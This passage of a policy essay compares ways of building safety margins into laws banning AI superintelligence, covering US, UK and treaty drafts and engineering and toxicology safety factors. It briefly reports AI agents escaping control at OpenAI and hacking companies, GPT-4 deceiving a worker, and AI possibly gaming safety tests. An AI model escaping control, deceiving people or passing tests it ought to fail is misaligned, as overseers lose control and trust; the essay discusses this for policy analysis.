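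Rapid recent progress leaves more hidden risk than the same progress made long ago, as the ten-step example shows. Suppose developers take five steps in a rush. The probability that they have passed the danger point is 1/2, and at first their survival is no evidence that they haven't. If they then wait until half of all such disasters would have shown themselves, and nothing happens, the probability falls to 1/3. If nothing has happened by the time nine-tenths would have, it falls to 1/11.

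If retreating would limit the damage, the best response to a large legacy can be to retreat, wait and return. In one of the paper's simulated epidemics, the planner imposes a complete lockdown in case the health system is already heading for collapse, then relaxes it as that fear fades. Infections eventually return to their starting level. Tankov (2025) finds a similar alternation between strong and weak climate policy when measurements of a tipping point are noisy.

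If retreating would do little good, a larger legacy is a reason to go further and enjoy the benefits while they last. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism. In another simulated epidemic, a planner who is sure no collapse is pending stops at an infection level of 50, while one who is sure a collapse is coming lets infections rise to 110.

AI could fit either case, because developers can switch off a model that runs only on their own servers but can't recall published weights. But the argument for fatalism is weak where the loss is extinction. Unless people are almost certain that the catastrophe is already under way, the remaining chance of avoiding it outweighs a few more years of benefits. A pause also gives harm from earlier steps time to appear, a benefit that the simpler models leave out. Liski and Salanié assume that the hazard rate never falls as the level rises, so these results can't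 cover the most reassuring column of the table.

### The case for small steps

AI developers can test each system before they build the next, study how it fails and try out ways to control it, whereas the climbers in the parable learn nothing from the rungs they stand on. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, an older essay, describes a comfortably slow scenario in which AI reaches average human intelligence in 2070 and Einstein's level in 2120. People would have fifty years to work with AI systems as equals and "test and retest their programming".

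Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, has a version that doesn't need half a century. At each stage, people need enough time to make the next stage's systems safe. Human researchers are too few and too slow, but AI can do much of the research. Halting too early would give up the systems best able to help, along with any other benefits they could bring. Carlsmith also worries that international restraint would concentrate power or give authoritarian governments an advantage, and that progress held back for years could later reach a society that had not adapted to it. He still thinks the ideal case for restraint is strong, and wants governments to start "building the brakes" so that they can stop if the evidence gets worse.

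A small change to the ladder example shows how much testing might achieve. Suppose that nine times in ten, the rung just below the fatal one creaks, and that climbers who hear it stop climbing permanently. They can also hear a creak at their starting point.

- If they climb one rung at a time, they have a 10% chance of dying.
- If they climb two at a time, they skip half the rungs that might have creaked, and the chance rises to 55%.
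- If they go for the top in one leap, it is 91%.

Without any creaks to warn them, all three ways of climbing to the top are certain to kill them. So small steps can greatly reduce the risk if each is shorter than the distance at which warnings appear and people stop when they hear one.

One of the main disagreements about AI risk is whether such warnings will come. In a 2018 essay that Yudkowsky later disputed line by line, the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote that the two sides disagree less about what a superintelligence would do than about what happens before one exists. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists this disagreement among three questions the book leaves open.

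AI's record in the board game Go suggests that warnings could be brief. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Problem* that AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one to the best. Go is a narrow skill, and general ability has risen more steadily. But METR's latest measurements have the time horizon doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double more than three times during a year spent understanding a warning.

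*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon reached the internet, and by July were hacking other companies. These incidents count against the idea that the first sign of trouble will be the last. But OpenAI didn't disclose them until the end of July, and outsiders learned only in August that the incidents were much worse than the company had first implied. At METR's rate, that delay amounts to most of a doubling. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by November Christiano was predicting that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months, and was calling for a pause until alignment and security were in much better shape.

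## How draft laws forbid the approach to superintelligence

A legislature that doubts it would recognise a warning, or act on one in time, can forbid the approach to superintelligence as well as superintelligence itself. Three drafts from 2025 and 2026 do this in different ways. The US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw AI systems that have any of six listed traits. The UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would make it a crime to improve certain dangerous skills. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would cap the computation used in training.

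None of these proposals is in force or likely to be soon. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, says the American bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. The British government doesn't support its counterpart, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty doesn't yet exist. Still, anyone who wants to put a margin into law has to choose among these forms or combine them, and each has different flaws.

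### A list of forbidden traits

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their bill, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill permanently bans systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The outline that Sanders and Casar issued on 3 September set a lower threshold for the first category, which also included systems that only match human performance.

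The bill creates a margin below superintelligence by also forbidding anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Deployment inside the developer's own company counts. Del Schlangen, who criticised the bill in the magazine Reason in November 2026, quotes its definition of the term as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is hacking into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports three more: giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

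"Could lead to" is loose enough that lawyers could chain several such links together. If automated research could lead to superintelligence, and better programming tools could lead to automated research, then better programming tools could lead to superintelligence too. A prosecutor could use this form of the sorites argument to extend the prohibition, step by step, from superintelligence down to less advanced work. The six listed traits give a court a clearer test, provided it treats the list as complete.

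The bill does not quantify these traits. A poker program that bluffs deceives humans, and much ordinary software modifies itself when it installs an update. A sensible judge would probably interpret the list according to the bill's purpose and acquit the developer of a poker program. But with up to 20 years in prison at stake, developers may not want to rely on that, and a cautious one would leave an extra margin below the legal limit.

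The sponsors' outline contains a second margin in its definition of superintelligence, which covers a system that exhibits the forbidden capabilities or "can easily be modified" to exhibit them. Without this clause, a developer could stop one easy step short of S and sell the system to someone who would take that step. But the clause defines the margin by the effort needed to reach S rather than by capability. A system that was hard to upgrade in 2026 may therefore become illegal in 2028 because better tools have made it easy to upgrade, even if nobody has changed the system itself. "Easily" is also vague in the same way as "heap", since there is no sharp line between easy and hard modifications.

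Alongside the traits, the bill has a simpler rule based on training compute. According to Stan, it would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is staffed and has issued clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. They would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call.

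### A limit on improvement

The British bill does not say how capable a system may be, short of superintelligence. It restricts how much anyone may improve one. One supporter, whom the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes, described superintelligent AI as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", and the bill's drafters picked out the skills that such a power would need. The draft that ControlAI dated May 2026, four months before Alex Sobel took the bill up in Parliament, names four of these "precursor skills":

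- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into seriously harmful acts
- acquiring money
- developing weapons and other high-risk technology

A capability counts only if the system can exercise it "independently", with no meaningful human direction. Adding a human supervisor to a system that doesn't need one makes no difference, because the test is what the system could do alone.

Under the draft, a person who deliberately carries out activities "designed to produce a material improvement" in one of the four skills is treated as facilitating superintelligence, and the maximum sentence is life. If a person causes such an improvement without aiming for it, the draft presumes that there was a substantial risk of developing superintelligence or helping to do so. The prosecution must still show that the person ignored the risk or went ahead where a reasonable expert would have stopped.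 Breaking the government's prescribed precautions, such as filtering dangerous material out of training data, is enough to establish recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary.

How much the draft law forbids therefore depends on the meaning of "material". An improvement is material if a qualified evaluator would consider it "a meaningful increase in the AI system's capacity" in that skill. Ministers may prescribe tests and thresholds, but these serve only as evidence, which a court could disregard.

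A rule against improving AI systems applies however weak a system was to begin with. A security team might train a small model, far less capable than the best, to find holes in hospital networks before criminals do. If the model goes from hopeless to mediocre at breaking in unaided, that is surely a meaningful increase, and under the draft an intention "to produce benefits of any kind" is expressly no defence. The team would have committed a serious crime, even though its model is much weaker than a product that others may lawfully go on using.

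The draft also makes the converse mistake of leaving strong systems alone because they have stopped improving or because they improved elsewhere. Using a powerful model is an offence only if it is already a superintelligence, and the draft doesn't cover work carried out wholly abroad unless someone in Britain directs it. Google DeepMind, for example, could not escape the law by moving its computers out of London. A separate section seems meant to close part of this gap. It lets the minister issue an emergency direction when a precursor skill "has reached, or is approaching" a level that threatens national security, whether or not anyone has broken the law. This power depends on how capable a system is, not on whether it is improving, though the draft leaves the threshold to the minister's judgment.

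The British draft also bans anyone from pursuing the objective of enabling AI systems that act with "material autonomy" to do a substantial part of AI research, with the same maximum penalty. If automated research is the point of no return, P, this clause guards against reaching it. The American bill applies based on what a system can do, whereas this ban depends on what people are trying to achieve, so a British project could be illegal even if it failed.

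But the definition has a loophole. A system lacks material autonomy if a person has specified or approved its objectives and methods before each material stage. The draft discounts "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement for the four skills but has no such wording for automated research, so a manager who clicked "approve" on every plan the AI proposed might keep the whole operation legal.

### A cap on computation

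Scher and colleagues avoid words like "material" by setting limits on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training AI in 2024, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in practice. Ten of them would reach the monitored range in about a month, and a thousand would reach the ban in the same time. It would take ten thousand to reach the American bill's pause threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in a month.

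The ban's threshold is low because nobody knows where the danger starts. Monitoring the range below it lets inspectors learn what moderately large runs produce, and check that a run declared as small stays small, before anyone is close to the forbidden level.

The great advantage of a cap of this kind over the two bills is that developers can reliably tell whether a training run is legal before they start it. They can work out in advance how much computation the run will take, but a model's traits and skills become apparent only once the model exists.

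The drawback is that computation is a crude proxy for danger. ESM3, EvolutionaryScale's 2024 protein-design model, took slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. It would be illegal under the cap without an exemption, though it can't hold a conversation or run a company. A protein model may pose biological dangers, but those are a different reason to regulate it. DeepSeek-R1 is over the treaty's limit but below the threshold for the American pause.

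The systems that the cap wrongly misses include those that owe their abilities to something other than a large training run, such as a copy of a stronger model made with little compute, or an old model with better software around it. Better algorithms would also weaken the cap, but more slowly. If they made training three times as efficient every year, then after two years 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ today, and the treaty's cap would be about as permissive as the American one is now. Scher and colleagues believe that their agreement would be enough to prevent superintelligence if countries adopted it today, but that new methods could weaken it. The treaty therefore restricts research as well as training, which means someone has to decide which research counts, a problem that a FLOP count avoids.

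The three forms disagree about quite ordinary cases:

| System | US list of traits | UK limit on improvement | Treaty cap on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-design model, just over 10²⁴ FLOP | Illegal if it gives uplift to biological weapons | Legal if it needs real human direction | Illegal without an exemption |
| Security agent that breaks into networks unaided, 10²³ FLOP | Illegal | Illegal to make it meaningfully better | Legal but monitored |
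| Leading 2026 model that nobody updates | Illegal, on the sponsors' own description of today's AI | Legal, unless the minister issues an emergency direction | No new training, so the cap doesn't apply |
| AI research agent whose managers approve every stage | Illegal | Probably outside the ban on automated research | Depends on the research restrictions |

Combining the forms could reduce some of these errors. For instance, a law might require testing from developers who exceed a low computation limit, but ban systems based on their measured skills. Adding one ban to another is less attractive because, although it would catch systems that a single rule misses, it would also outlaw everything that any of the rules catches by mistake.

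### A hundred immaterial steps

The British draft has a weakness that the other two mostly escape. It asks whether an improvement is a meaningful increase, but doesn't say what to compare the system with. The natural reading is the version before. Suppose that a developer releases a hundred updates, each of which lengthens the system's time horizon by 1%. No evaluator would call a gain of 1% meaningful. Yet

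$$1.01^{100} \approx 2.7$$

so the last version has a horizon 2.7 times as long as the first. At METR's latest doubling rate, the best systems improve by that much in just over five months. A developer could keep up with them by making one immaterial update every day and a half.

This is baseline drift, in which each new version becomes the standard for judging the next. A stricter definition of "material" slows the drift but doesn't end it. If the limit were 10% over the previous version, 25 updates of just under 10% would multiply the horizon more than tenfold.

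A prosecutor could argue that the hundred updates were a single course of conduct, because the draft refers to "activities" designed to produce a material improvement. A court might accept this, particularly if the developer had planned to reach 2.7 times the starting level. This reading would cover a company that wrote down its target, but would be less useful against one that kept making its product slightly better, as software companies do. A criminal court might also be reluctant to treat a hundred lawful acts as one unlawful act without clearer wording.

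The better remedy is a fixed baseline, which compares every version with the same earlier system. If the limit is 10% over that system, the developer can make nine updates of 1% each, which compound to 9.4%. The tenth is illegal because it takes the total to 10.5%, even though it is no larger than the first. The developer can predict this in advance.

American regulators of medical devices already work like this. The maker of an approved insulin pump, for example, can make small changes without asking permission, but must apply again before making one that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under the Food and Drug Administration's 2017 guidance, manufacturers should compare each changed device with the version the agency most recently cleared, and consider the cumulative effect of every change since then. A series of harmless changes can therefore require a new application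 even if the latest change alone would not.

The same system can also let drift back in. A new device can get clearance because it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, which may itself have been cleared for resembling an older one. In 2013 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a history of the comparisons behind a metal hip implant that its manufacturer had recalled. They went back more than fifty years. As in a sorites series, each device had seemed close enough to the one before. Resetting the baseline at every approval is safe only if the regulator examines the whole system each time, not just what has changed since the last approval.

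An AI law also needs an event that fixes the baseline. Under the American bill, this could be the new department's approval, which each advanced system would need before release. The British draft has no approval stage, but it could compare all later systems with those that existed on a set date, such as the day the Act comes into force.

They would also have to choose whose system to use as the baseline. If each company's baseline were its own model, a 10% limit would let a developer with a 40-hour horizon go to 44 hours but hold one with a 4-hour horizon to 4.4 hours. The law would protect the leader's position and forbid the follower from building systems far less capable than those the leader already sells. A common baseline, taken from the best system on the chosen date, avoids this.

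But a limit on increments with a common, fixed baseline is a limit on level. "No more than 10% above the best system of 1 January 2027" defines a trigger level T, as "no more than 44 hours" does, and stating the number would be simpler. Such a law would freeze the four precursor skills close to the current frontier. That may be what the bill's supporters want, and they can defend that position. The freeze would also be hard to confine to those four skills, because a model that gets better at writing software generally gets better at breaking into it. The draft's requirement for precautions against abilities that are likely to carry over reflects this problem.

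Caps on computation can also allow gradual increases if they apply to each training run separately. A developer could do ten runs of 9 × 10²³ FLOP, each starting from the weights the last one produced, and train one model with nine times the treaty's limit without violating the treaty. To prevent this, a cap has to apply to the total computation used to produce a model's weights, across all training runs.

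### Are today's systems already illegal?

Writing in Reason, Schlangen mainly objects that the American bill would outlaw AI that companies have already built. Much of the evidence for this comes from the bill's sponsors, whose press release said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill forbids both abilities. Someone might dispute whether the doubled pace of progress that METR estimated at Anthropic amounts to "greatly" accelerating research, but Schlangen points out that the word "automate" has no such qualifier. Because the bill bans possession, on a plain reading it would also apply to a hospital or university that keeps its own copy of such a model.

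The list may cover even earlier models, including GPT-4, if deceiving humans is a precursor trait. In a test before its release in 2023, GPT-4 claimed to be a person with poor eyesight to get a gig worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots.

According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke hopefully of "medical breakthroughs". Much narrow software would survive, including most programs that read X-rays, but the objection concerns the general-purpose models at the frontier. In their outline of the bill, Sanders and Casar want the new department to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but only "the removal of dangerous capabilities" from frontier systems, and they give unauthorised cyberattacks as an example. They seem to expect companies to repair today's models rather than delete them. If so, the bill needs to give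 companies time to make the repairs, since a flat ban on possession would make them criminals while they worked.

The sponsors could also accept the charge. They cited the abilities of current models as reasons for the bill, and Sanders has compared AI development to driving toward a cliff, where "you hit the brakes". Some people in the industry agree. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who backs the bill, told Cappelletti that an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome on the present course. Someone who believes that would think it right for the law to cover today's frontier models.

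Schlangen also objects that the American bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. That is true of any ban with a margin, and of many uncontroversial laws. The state restricts private stocks of plutonium, for example, before they hurt anyone. Such laws cover things that inspectors can identify and weigh, and that have a solid connection to the harm. The traits listed in the bill vary a great deal in how strong that connection is. A system that can do AI research by itself may be close to the point of no return, while one that can tell a lie may be nowhere near it, as the years since GPT-4 suggest. Putting both on one list, with the same penalty, makes the bill easier to attack than it needed to be.

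Schlangen also faults the penalties for covering reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. People can only be reckless about a limit they had some chance of recognizing, though punishing recklessness seems right when the harm could be enormous. The British draft is severe, but it handles this better through a self-reporting scheme. A developer who took the prescribed precautions and still produced a forbidden improvement by accident could report it without fear of prosecution. Any capability limit gives developers a reason to avoid testing, and the scheme would weaken that too.

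Others who worry about superintelligence think the bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Casar has since moved towards a narrower proposal. In November he wrote "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He then told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" against it would be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans.

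Recursive self-improvement is the most defensible item on the original list because the case that it lies near P is the strongest. It still needs a definition, since Schlangen found that the phrase appears only once in the September bill, without an explanation. Congress could borrow the British draft's detailed definition of automated research, but it would first have to fix the approval clause, which would let a company comply by employing someone just to give approval.

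## Safety factors in engineering and uncertainty factors in toxicology

None of these drafts works out how large its margin should be. Scher and colleagues' reason for a low cap would support 10²³ FLOP about as well as 10²⁴. Engineers and toxicologists have been setting safety margins for much longer. Bridge builders decide how much more than its load a bridge must be able to bear, and food regulators decide how far below a harmful dose people should stay. Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson (2006), in *Generalizing the safety factor approach*, noticed that the two professions had similar problems but found no sign that they had discussed them with each other.

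*Safety Factors and Exposure Limits* (Hansson, 2010) describes a safety factor as the largest burden that people believe a system can take without damage, divided by the largest burden they allow. This definition fits both engineering and toxicology, because the burden can be the weight on a bridge or the dose a person receives.

### Strength over load

A bridge with a safety factor of 2 should hold twice the heaviest load it will carry. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) traces the term to an engineering manual of 1858. In the 1860s the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts under tension. A modern structure may need several factors, such as one against bending out of shape and another against metal fatigue. Air traffic controllers instead use an additive margin, which is a minimum distance between aircraft.

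A single safety factor doesn't show which quantities are uncertain, so many building codes use partial factors. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) explains the method in simplified form. The engineer starts from pessimistic figures, typically a load that the real one will exceed only 5% of the time and a strength that 95% of the material will exceed. She multiplies the load by one factor and divides the strength by another, and the design passes if the reduced strength is at least as great as the increased load. Each factor can contain smaller ones for measurement error, flaws in the engineer's model, and the number of people who will be in or near the structure. One set of values in the European code for foundations multiplies variable loads such as traffic by 1.3 but leaves permanent loads unchanged, because the weight of a wall is easier to predict than future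 traffic.

The size of a factor says little about safety unless we also know how much strength and load vary. Suppose that a type of bridge has an average strength of 200 tonnes and carries an average peak load of 100, a factor of 2. Engineers measure its safety with the reliability index:

$$\beta=\frac{\text{mean strength}-\text{mean load}}{\sqrt{\text{variance of strength}+\text{variance of load}}}$$

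The denominator is the standard deviation of the gap between strength and load, if the two vary independently. The index β is therefore the number of standard deviations between the average gap and zero, the point at which the bridge fails. If strength and load are both normally distributed, the probability of failure follows directly from β.

- With standard deviations of 20 tonnes each, β is 100/28.3, or about 3.5, and the probability of failure is about 0.0002.
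- With standard deviations of 40 tonnes each, β is 100/56.6, or about 1.8, and the probability of failure is about 0.04.

With the same safety factor, the second bridge is nearly 200 times as likely to fail as the first. To match the first, it would need a factor of 3. Partial factors account for the difference because they start from pessimistic figures for load and strength. For the first bridge, those are a load of 133 tonnes and a strength of 167, which leaves some room for further factors. For the second, they are a load of 166 and a strength of 134, so the design fails the check even without further factors.

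*Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* concludes that no single value of the safety factor has any engineering significance, and that the probability of failure should replace it. That would be an improvement if engineers knew the probability, but the figure of 0.0002 depends on the assumption that strength and load follow bell curves. If they follow lognormal curves with the same means and standard deviations, the probability is about 0.0007, more than three times as high. Hansson points out that test data are often too sparse to tell such curves apart, because they differ most at the extremes, where structures fail. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, holds that probabilities should in principle be able to handle every uncertainty, but finds that engineers still use simplified calculations in daily practice and add other safeguards.

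### What the factor is for

Standard accounts of structural engineering, as Hansson summarises them, have safety factors cover five sources of failure:

- heavier loads than anyone foresaw
- weaker materials than anyone foresaw
- an imperfect theory of how the structure fails
- ways of failing that nobody knows about
- human error, for example in the design

Engineers can often describe variation in loads and materials with probabilities. The other three are mistakes in the calculation or its assumptions, and a calculation can't easily include the chance that it is itself wrong.

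Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The estimated risk of sinking is so small that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they could be expected to save. Hansson argues that a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the estimate may be wrong and the result would be a disaster. In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson therefore treat the two methods as complementary, with probabilities most useful for setting priorities and comparing safety measures.

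The lifeboat argument is persuasive, but it sets no limit, because the possibility of error would also justify a second and third set of lifeboats. Hansson's own encyclopedia entry, *Safety Factors*, acknowledges that designers must always weigh the danger of too little reserve against the cost of unused reserve. Lifeboats are cheap compared with a ship. A wide margin in an AI law could lead to much greater losses, including any medicine or science the forbidden systems would have produced.

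### Stopping a reactor in time

A reactor can heat up in the seconds it takes to shut down, so nuclear engineers choose the shutdown point by working backwards from a safety limit. The plant must never exceed this limit if the barriers around its radioactive material are to stay intact. The analytical limit is the level at which the safety analysis assumes that shutdown begins. The trip setpoint is the instrument reading that actually starts the shutdown.

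Suppose a temperature must never pass 350°C. In the worst accident the designers consider, it rises by 2 degrees a second, and shutdown takes 5 seconds to take effect. The thermometer may also read up to 6 degrees too low.

| Level | Temperature | What the gap above it allows for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | 350°C | |
| Analytical limit | 340°C | 5 seconds' delay at 2 degrees a second |
| Trip setpoint | 334°C | Instrument error of up to 6 degrees |
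| Normal operation | 320°C | Ordinary fluctuations, which shouldn't shut the plant |

Each gap has one reason and one calculation behind it, so if the operator installs a better thermometer, the setpoint can move up without recalculating how fast the reactor heats. (Testing laboratories call a similar allowance for instrument error a guard band.) The analysis behind the limits is also cautious. According to a technical note from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, analysts usually work through a fixed list of accidents using deliberately conservative assumptions.

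This chain resembles the problem of an AI ban more closely than a bridge does. The safety limit corresponds to the superintelligence threshold S, or to the point of no return P if the ban has to stop progress before that point. The trip setpoint corresponds to the trigger level T. A law has to set T far enough below the limit to allow for tests that underestimate capabilities and for the time people need to act.

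### From rats to people

Because toxicologists can't test harmful doses on people, they give groups of animals different doses of a chemical and note the highest dose at which they observe no harm, called the "no observed adverse effect level" (NOAEL). Traditionally, they then divide it by 100 to get a limit for people.

Lehman and Fitzhugh, scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposed the figure in 1954. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2013) calls it arbitrary. The figure was supposed to cover differences between species, differences between people, and the possibility that chemicals in food make each other more harmful. An international expert committee accepted it in 1957 "in the absence of any evidence to the contrary".

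By the early 1980s regulators had reinterpreted the factor of 100 as 10 for differences between species times 10 for differences between people. It no longer covered combinations of chemicals, partly because there were unlimited numbers of them and very few data, but the total remained 100. Some experts continued to assume that it protected against combinations, and Martin and colleagues quote European scientific committees saying so in 2012.

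In 1993 the toxicologist Andrew Renwick divided each 10 again, into 4 for how a body absorbs, breaks down and excretes a chemical, and 2.5 for how strongly its tissues respond. The World Health Organization's chemical safety programme adopted the scheme the next year, but split the 10 for differences between people into two factors of 3.2. Scientists who had measured one of these differences for a particular chemical could now replace that part of the default and keep the rest. Renwick chose his numbers partly so that they would multiply to the old total and the scheme "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants!"

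Regulators apply further factors when experiments were too short or studies are missing. *Scientific Basis of Tolerable Daily Intake Derivation in Japan* lists the total factors used to set 46 Japanese limits. The most common was 1,000, used for 21 limits, while only 8 used 100. Limits based on human studies never used a factor above 10, which makes sense, since those studies remove the uncertainty about differences between animals and people.

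The NOAEL tends to be higher when the experiment is poor, because an experimenter who uses few animals is more likely to miss a harmful effect and so report a higher "safe" dose. Martin and colleagues mention NOAELs at which the true effect may be as large as 25%. To correct this flaw, toxicologists can use the benchmark dose. They fit a curve to all the results, find the dose that causes a chosen effect, and start from the lower end of its confidence interval. A small, noisy study has a wide interval and so leads to a stricter limit, which gives a manufacturer who wants a looser limit a reason to pay for a better study.

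### One dose, two methods

In *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects*, Chiu and Slob (2015) replace each fixed factor with a range of possible values and a probability for each. They developed the method alongside a World Health Organization project. In one of their examples, the dose of a chemical that changes rats' body weight by 5% lies between 5.6 and 11 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, with 90% confidence.

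The traditional method takes the lower end and divides by 100, which gives a limit of 0.056. The probabilistic method has three steps:

1. It keeps the whole range for the rat dose, with a middle value of about 8.
2. It converts this to a dose for the median person. Larger animals generally tolerate less per kilogram, so the dose falls by a factor of a little over 4, to somewhat less than 2. People and rats may also differ in their response to this particular chemical, by about a factor of three either way. The range is now 0.53 to 5.5.
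3. It finds the dose for the most sensitive 1% of people, who typically react at about a sixth of the median person's dose. That brings the middle value to roughly 0.3. But nobody is sure how much people vary, so the range widens to between 0.031 and 1.4.

A computer draws ten million combinations of these values to find the final range. The regulator can then take the low end, 0.031, as the limit. In this example, it is a little over half the traditional limit of 0.056. More importantly, it has an explicit meaning that the traditional limit lacks: with 95% confidence, no more than 1% of people exposed at that level would have a weight change of 5% or more. A regulator who finds 1% too many can choose another figure and recalculate.

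The traditional and probabilistic methods can give similar answers. For the industrial chemical HFPO-DA, *Integration of mechanistic and repeat dose toxicity data* arrives at 0.001 with the traditional method and 0.0005 with the probabilistic one. It also notes that the US Environmental Protection Agency has not yet written the newer probabilistic method into its rules.

### Is a hundred enough?

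Martin and colleagues reject some critics' argument that multiplying several worst cases must produce absurdly cautious limits, saying that the factors were never worst cases. Renwick described the two factors of 10 as adequate rather than extreme.

A factor of 100 appears to be larger than necessary for some chemicals and too small for others. Martin and colleagues calculated that a factor of about 15 would be enough for a typical chemical tested in rats, but that 100 would be too small for 15 to 20% of chemicals, and that covering 95% of chemicals would take more than 300. Other estimates of the share that 100 fails to cover range from under 5% to nearly 40%, largely because the analyses assume different probability distributions. Individual chemicals can also fall far outside the usual range. The lethal dose of one dioxin differs by a factor of up to 10,000 between hamsters and guinea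 pigs, so tests on hamsters alone would have greatly underestimated the danger to guinea pigs.

*Application of probabilistic methods to address variability and uncertainty in estimating risks* (Nielsen, Heiger-Bernays and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger check, in which Chiu and other researchers calculated more than 1,500 probabilistic limits for over 600 chemicals. At most of the existing official limits, the estimated risk of an effect was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, but the full range ran from below 1 in 10,000 to 62%. Limits that look equally strict therefore offer very unequal protection, although these are cautious estimates and the effects vary greatly in severity.

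Officials have often treated such limits as if there were no risk below them. *A science-based agenda for health-protective chemical assessments and decisions*, a consensus statement, rejects this view because some people react to doses that most people tolerate. It would be easy to make the same mistake with a trigger level T and assume that a system just below T is safe because it is legal.

### What AI lacks

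Hansson's list of what safety factors cover is a good argument for including some margin in an AI law. Tests may understate what a system can do, the theory of how people would lose control is poor, and nobody can list every way they might lose it. Bridge builders face these doubts too, but they have two centuries of experience with iron and steel. With superintelligence, most of the problem is not knowing how things fail. The reason for a margin therefore applies to AI at least as strongly as to bridges, but the methods for choosing its size are much harder to transfer.

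Engineers test steel samples until they break and study collapsed bridges, and toxicologists give some animals harmful doses of a chemical. A no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) is informative because a higher dose did harm. Without that result, it is merely the highest dose anyone has tried. No AI system so far has caused a permanent loss of control, so the present level of capability is likewise only the highest anyone has tried. Dividing that level by 100 would reduce a time horizon of a working week to 24 minutes. A ban starting there would begin well below systems that millions of people already use, but the limit would not be based on any evidence about where the danger is.

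Real AI failures, including the agents that escaped control inside OpenAI in 2026, are worth studying, as an engineer would study cracks in a bridge. They show a good deal about how control fails at present capability levels, but not how much further AI would have to advance before people could no longer regain control.

A safety factor also needs a scale on which ratios mean something. A load of 200 tonnes is twice a load of 100 tonnes, whether we weigh them in tonnes or pounds. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which sets Claude Sonnet 3.5 at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, has an arbitrary zero, so ratios between its scores have no fixed meaning. Suppose regulators placed superintelligence at 200. A safety factor of 2 would put T at 100, below both models. But Epoch AI could equally have numbered everything 100 points lower, with Sonnet at 30, GPT-5 at 50 and superintelligence at 100. The same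 safety factor would then put T at 50, level with GPT-5.

With an additive margin, 20 points below superintelligence is the same level of ability wherever the scale's zero is set. Training computation and time horizons have a true zero, so their ratios are meaningful, but equal ratios do not necessarily correspond to equal steps in ability, let alone in danger.

The third difference is that people are deliberately increasing AI capability. People's behavior can reduce safety margins in other fields too. Hansson cites evidence that drivers with better brakes drove faster or braked later, which used up some of the added safety. But AI companies compete to build more capable systems, whereas no company's business depends on bringing a bridge closer to collapse. At METR's latest doubling rate, a hundredfold margin in time horizon would last about two years. Unlike steel, a sufficiently capable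 AI system might also try to pass a safety test that it ought to fail.

Reactor engineers allow for a rising hazard, but they can calculate how fast it could rise, and the shutdown is automatic and takes seconds. An AI regulator would need time to test a system, interpret the results and probably argue in court. Meanwhile, progress might speed up, especially if AI systems were doing the research.

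### What survives

The most useful practice to borrow is giving each source of uncertainty its own named allowance, with a stated reason and a number that can change with new data. The names matter because an unnamed allowance can disappear unnoticed, as the one for combinations of chemicals did.

Regulators can estimate some of the allowances for AI without approaching superintelligence. They can measure how much scores vary when a test is repeated, or how much an existing model improves with further training. For these allowances, they could start with a cautious default, as toxicologists did, and replace it as evidence comes in. They could also follow the benchmark dose method and judge a system by the pessimistic end of its estimated range, which for capability is the upper end. A company with little test data would then face a stricter limit, so it would gain less from testing badly.

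No such experiment can locate S or P. The allowance for uncertainty about where they lie has to remain a judgment about how much risk to accept, and the law should openly describe it as one. Stating it to a decimal place alongside the measured allowances would be misleading.

Breaking a margin into parts doesn't guarantee that it was set honestly either. Renwick made his parts fit a total that regulators already used. A government that had decided to permit its own country's leading model could likewise choose allowances that put the limit just above that model. Publishing the reasons makes this easier to catch but can't prevent it.

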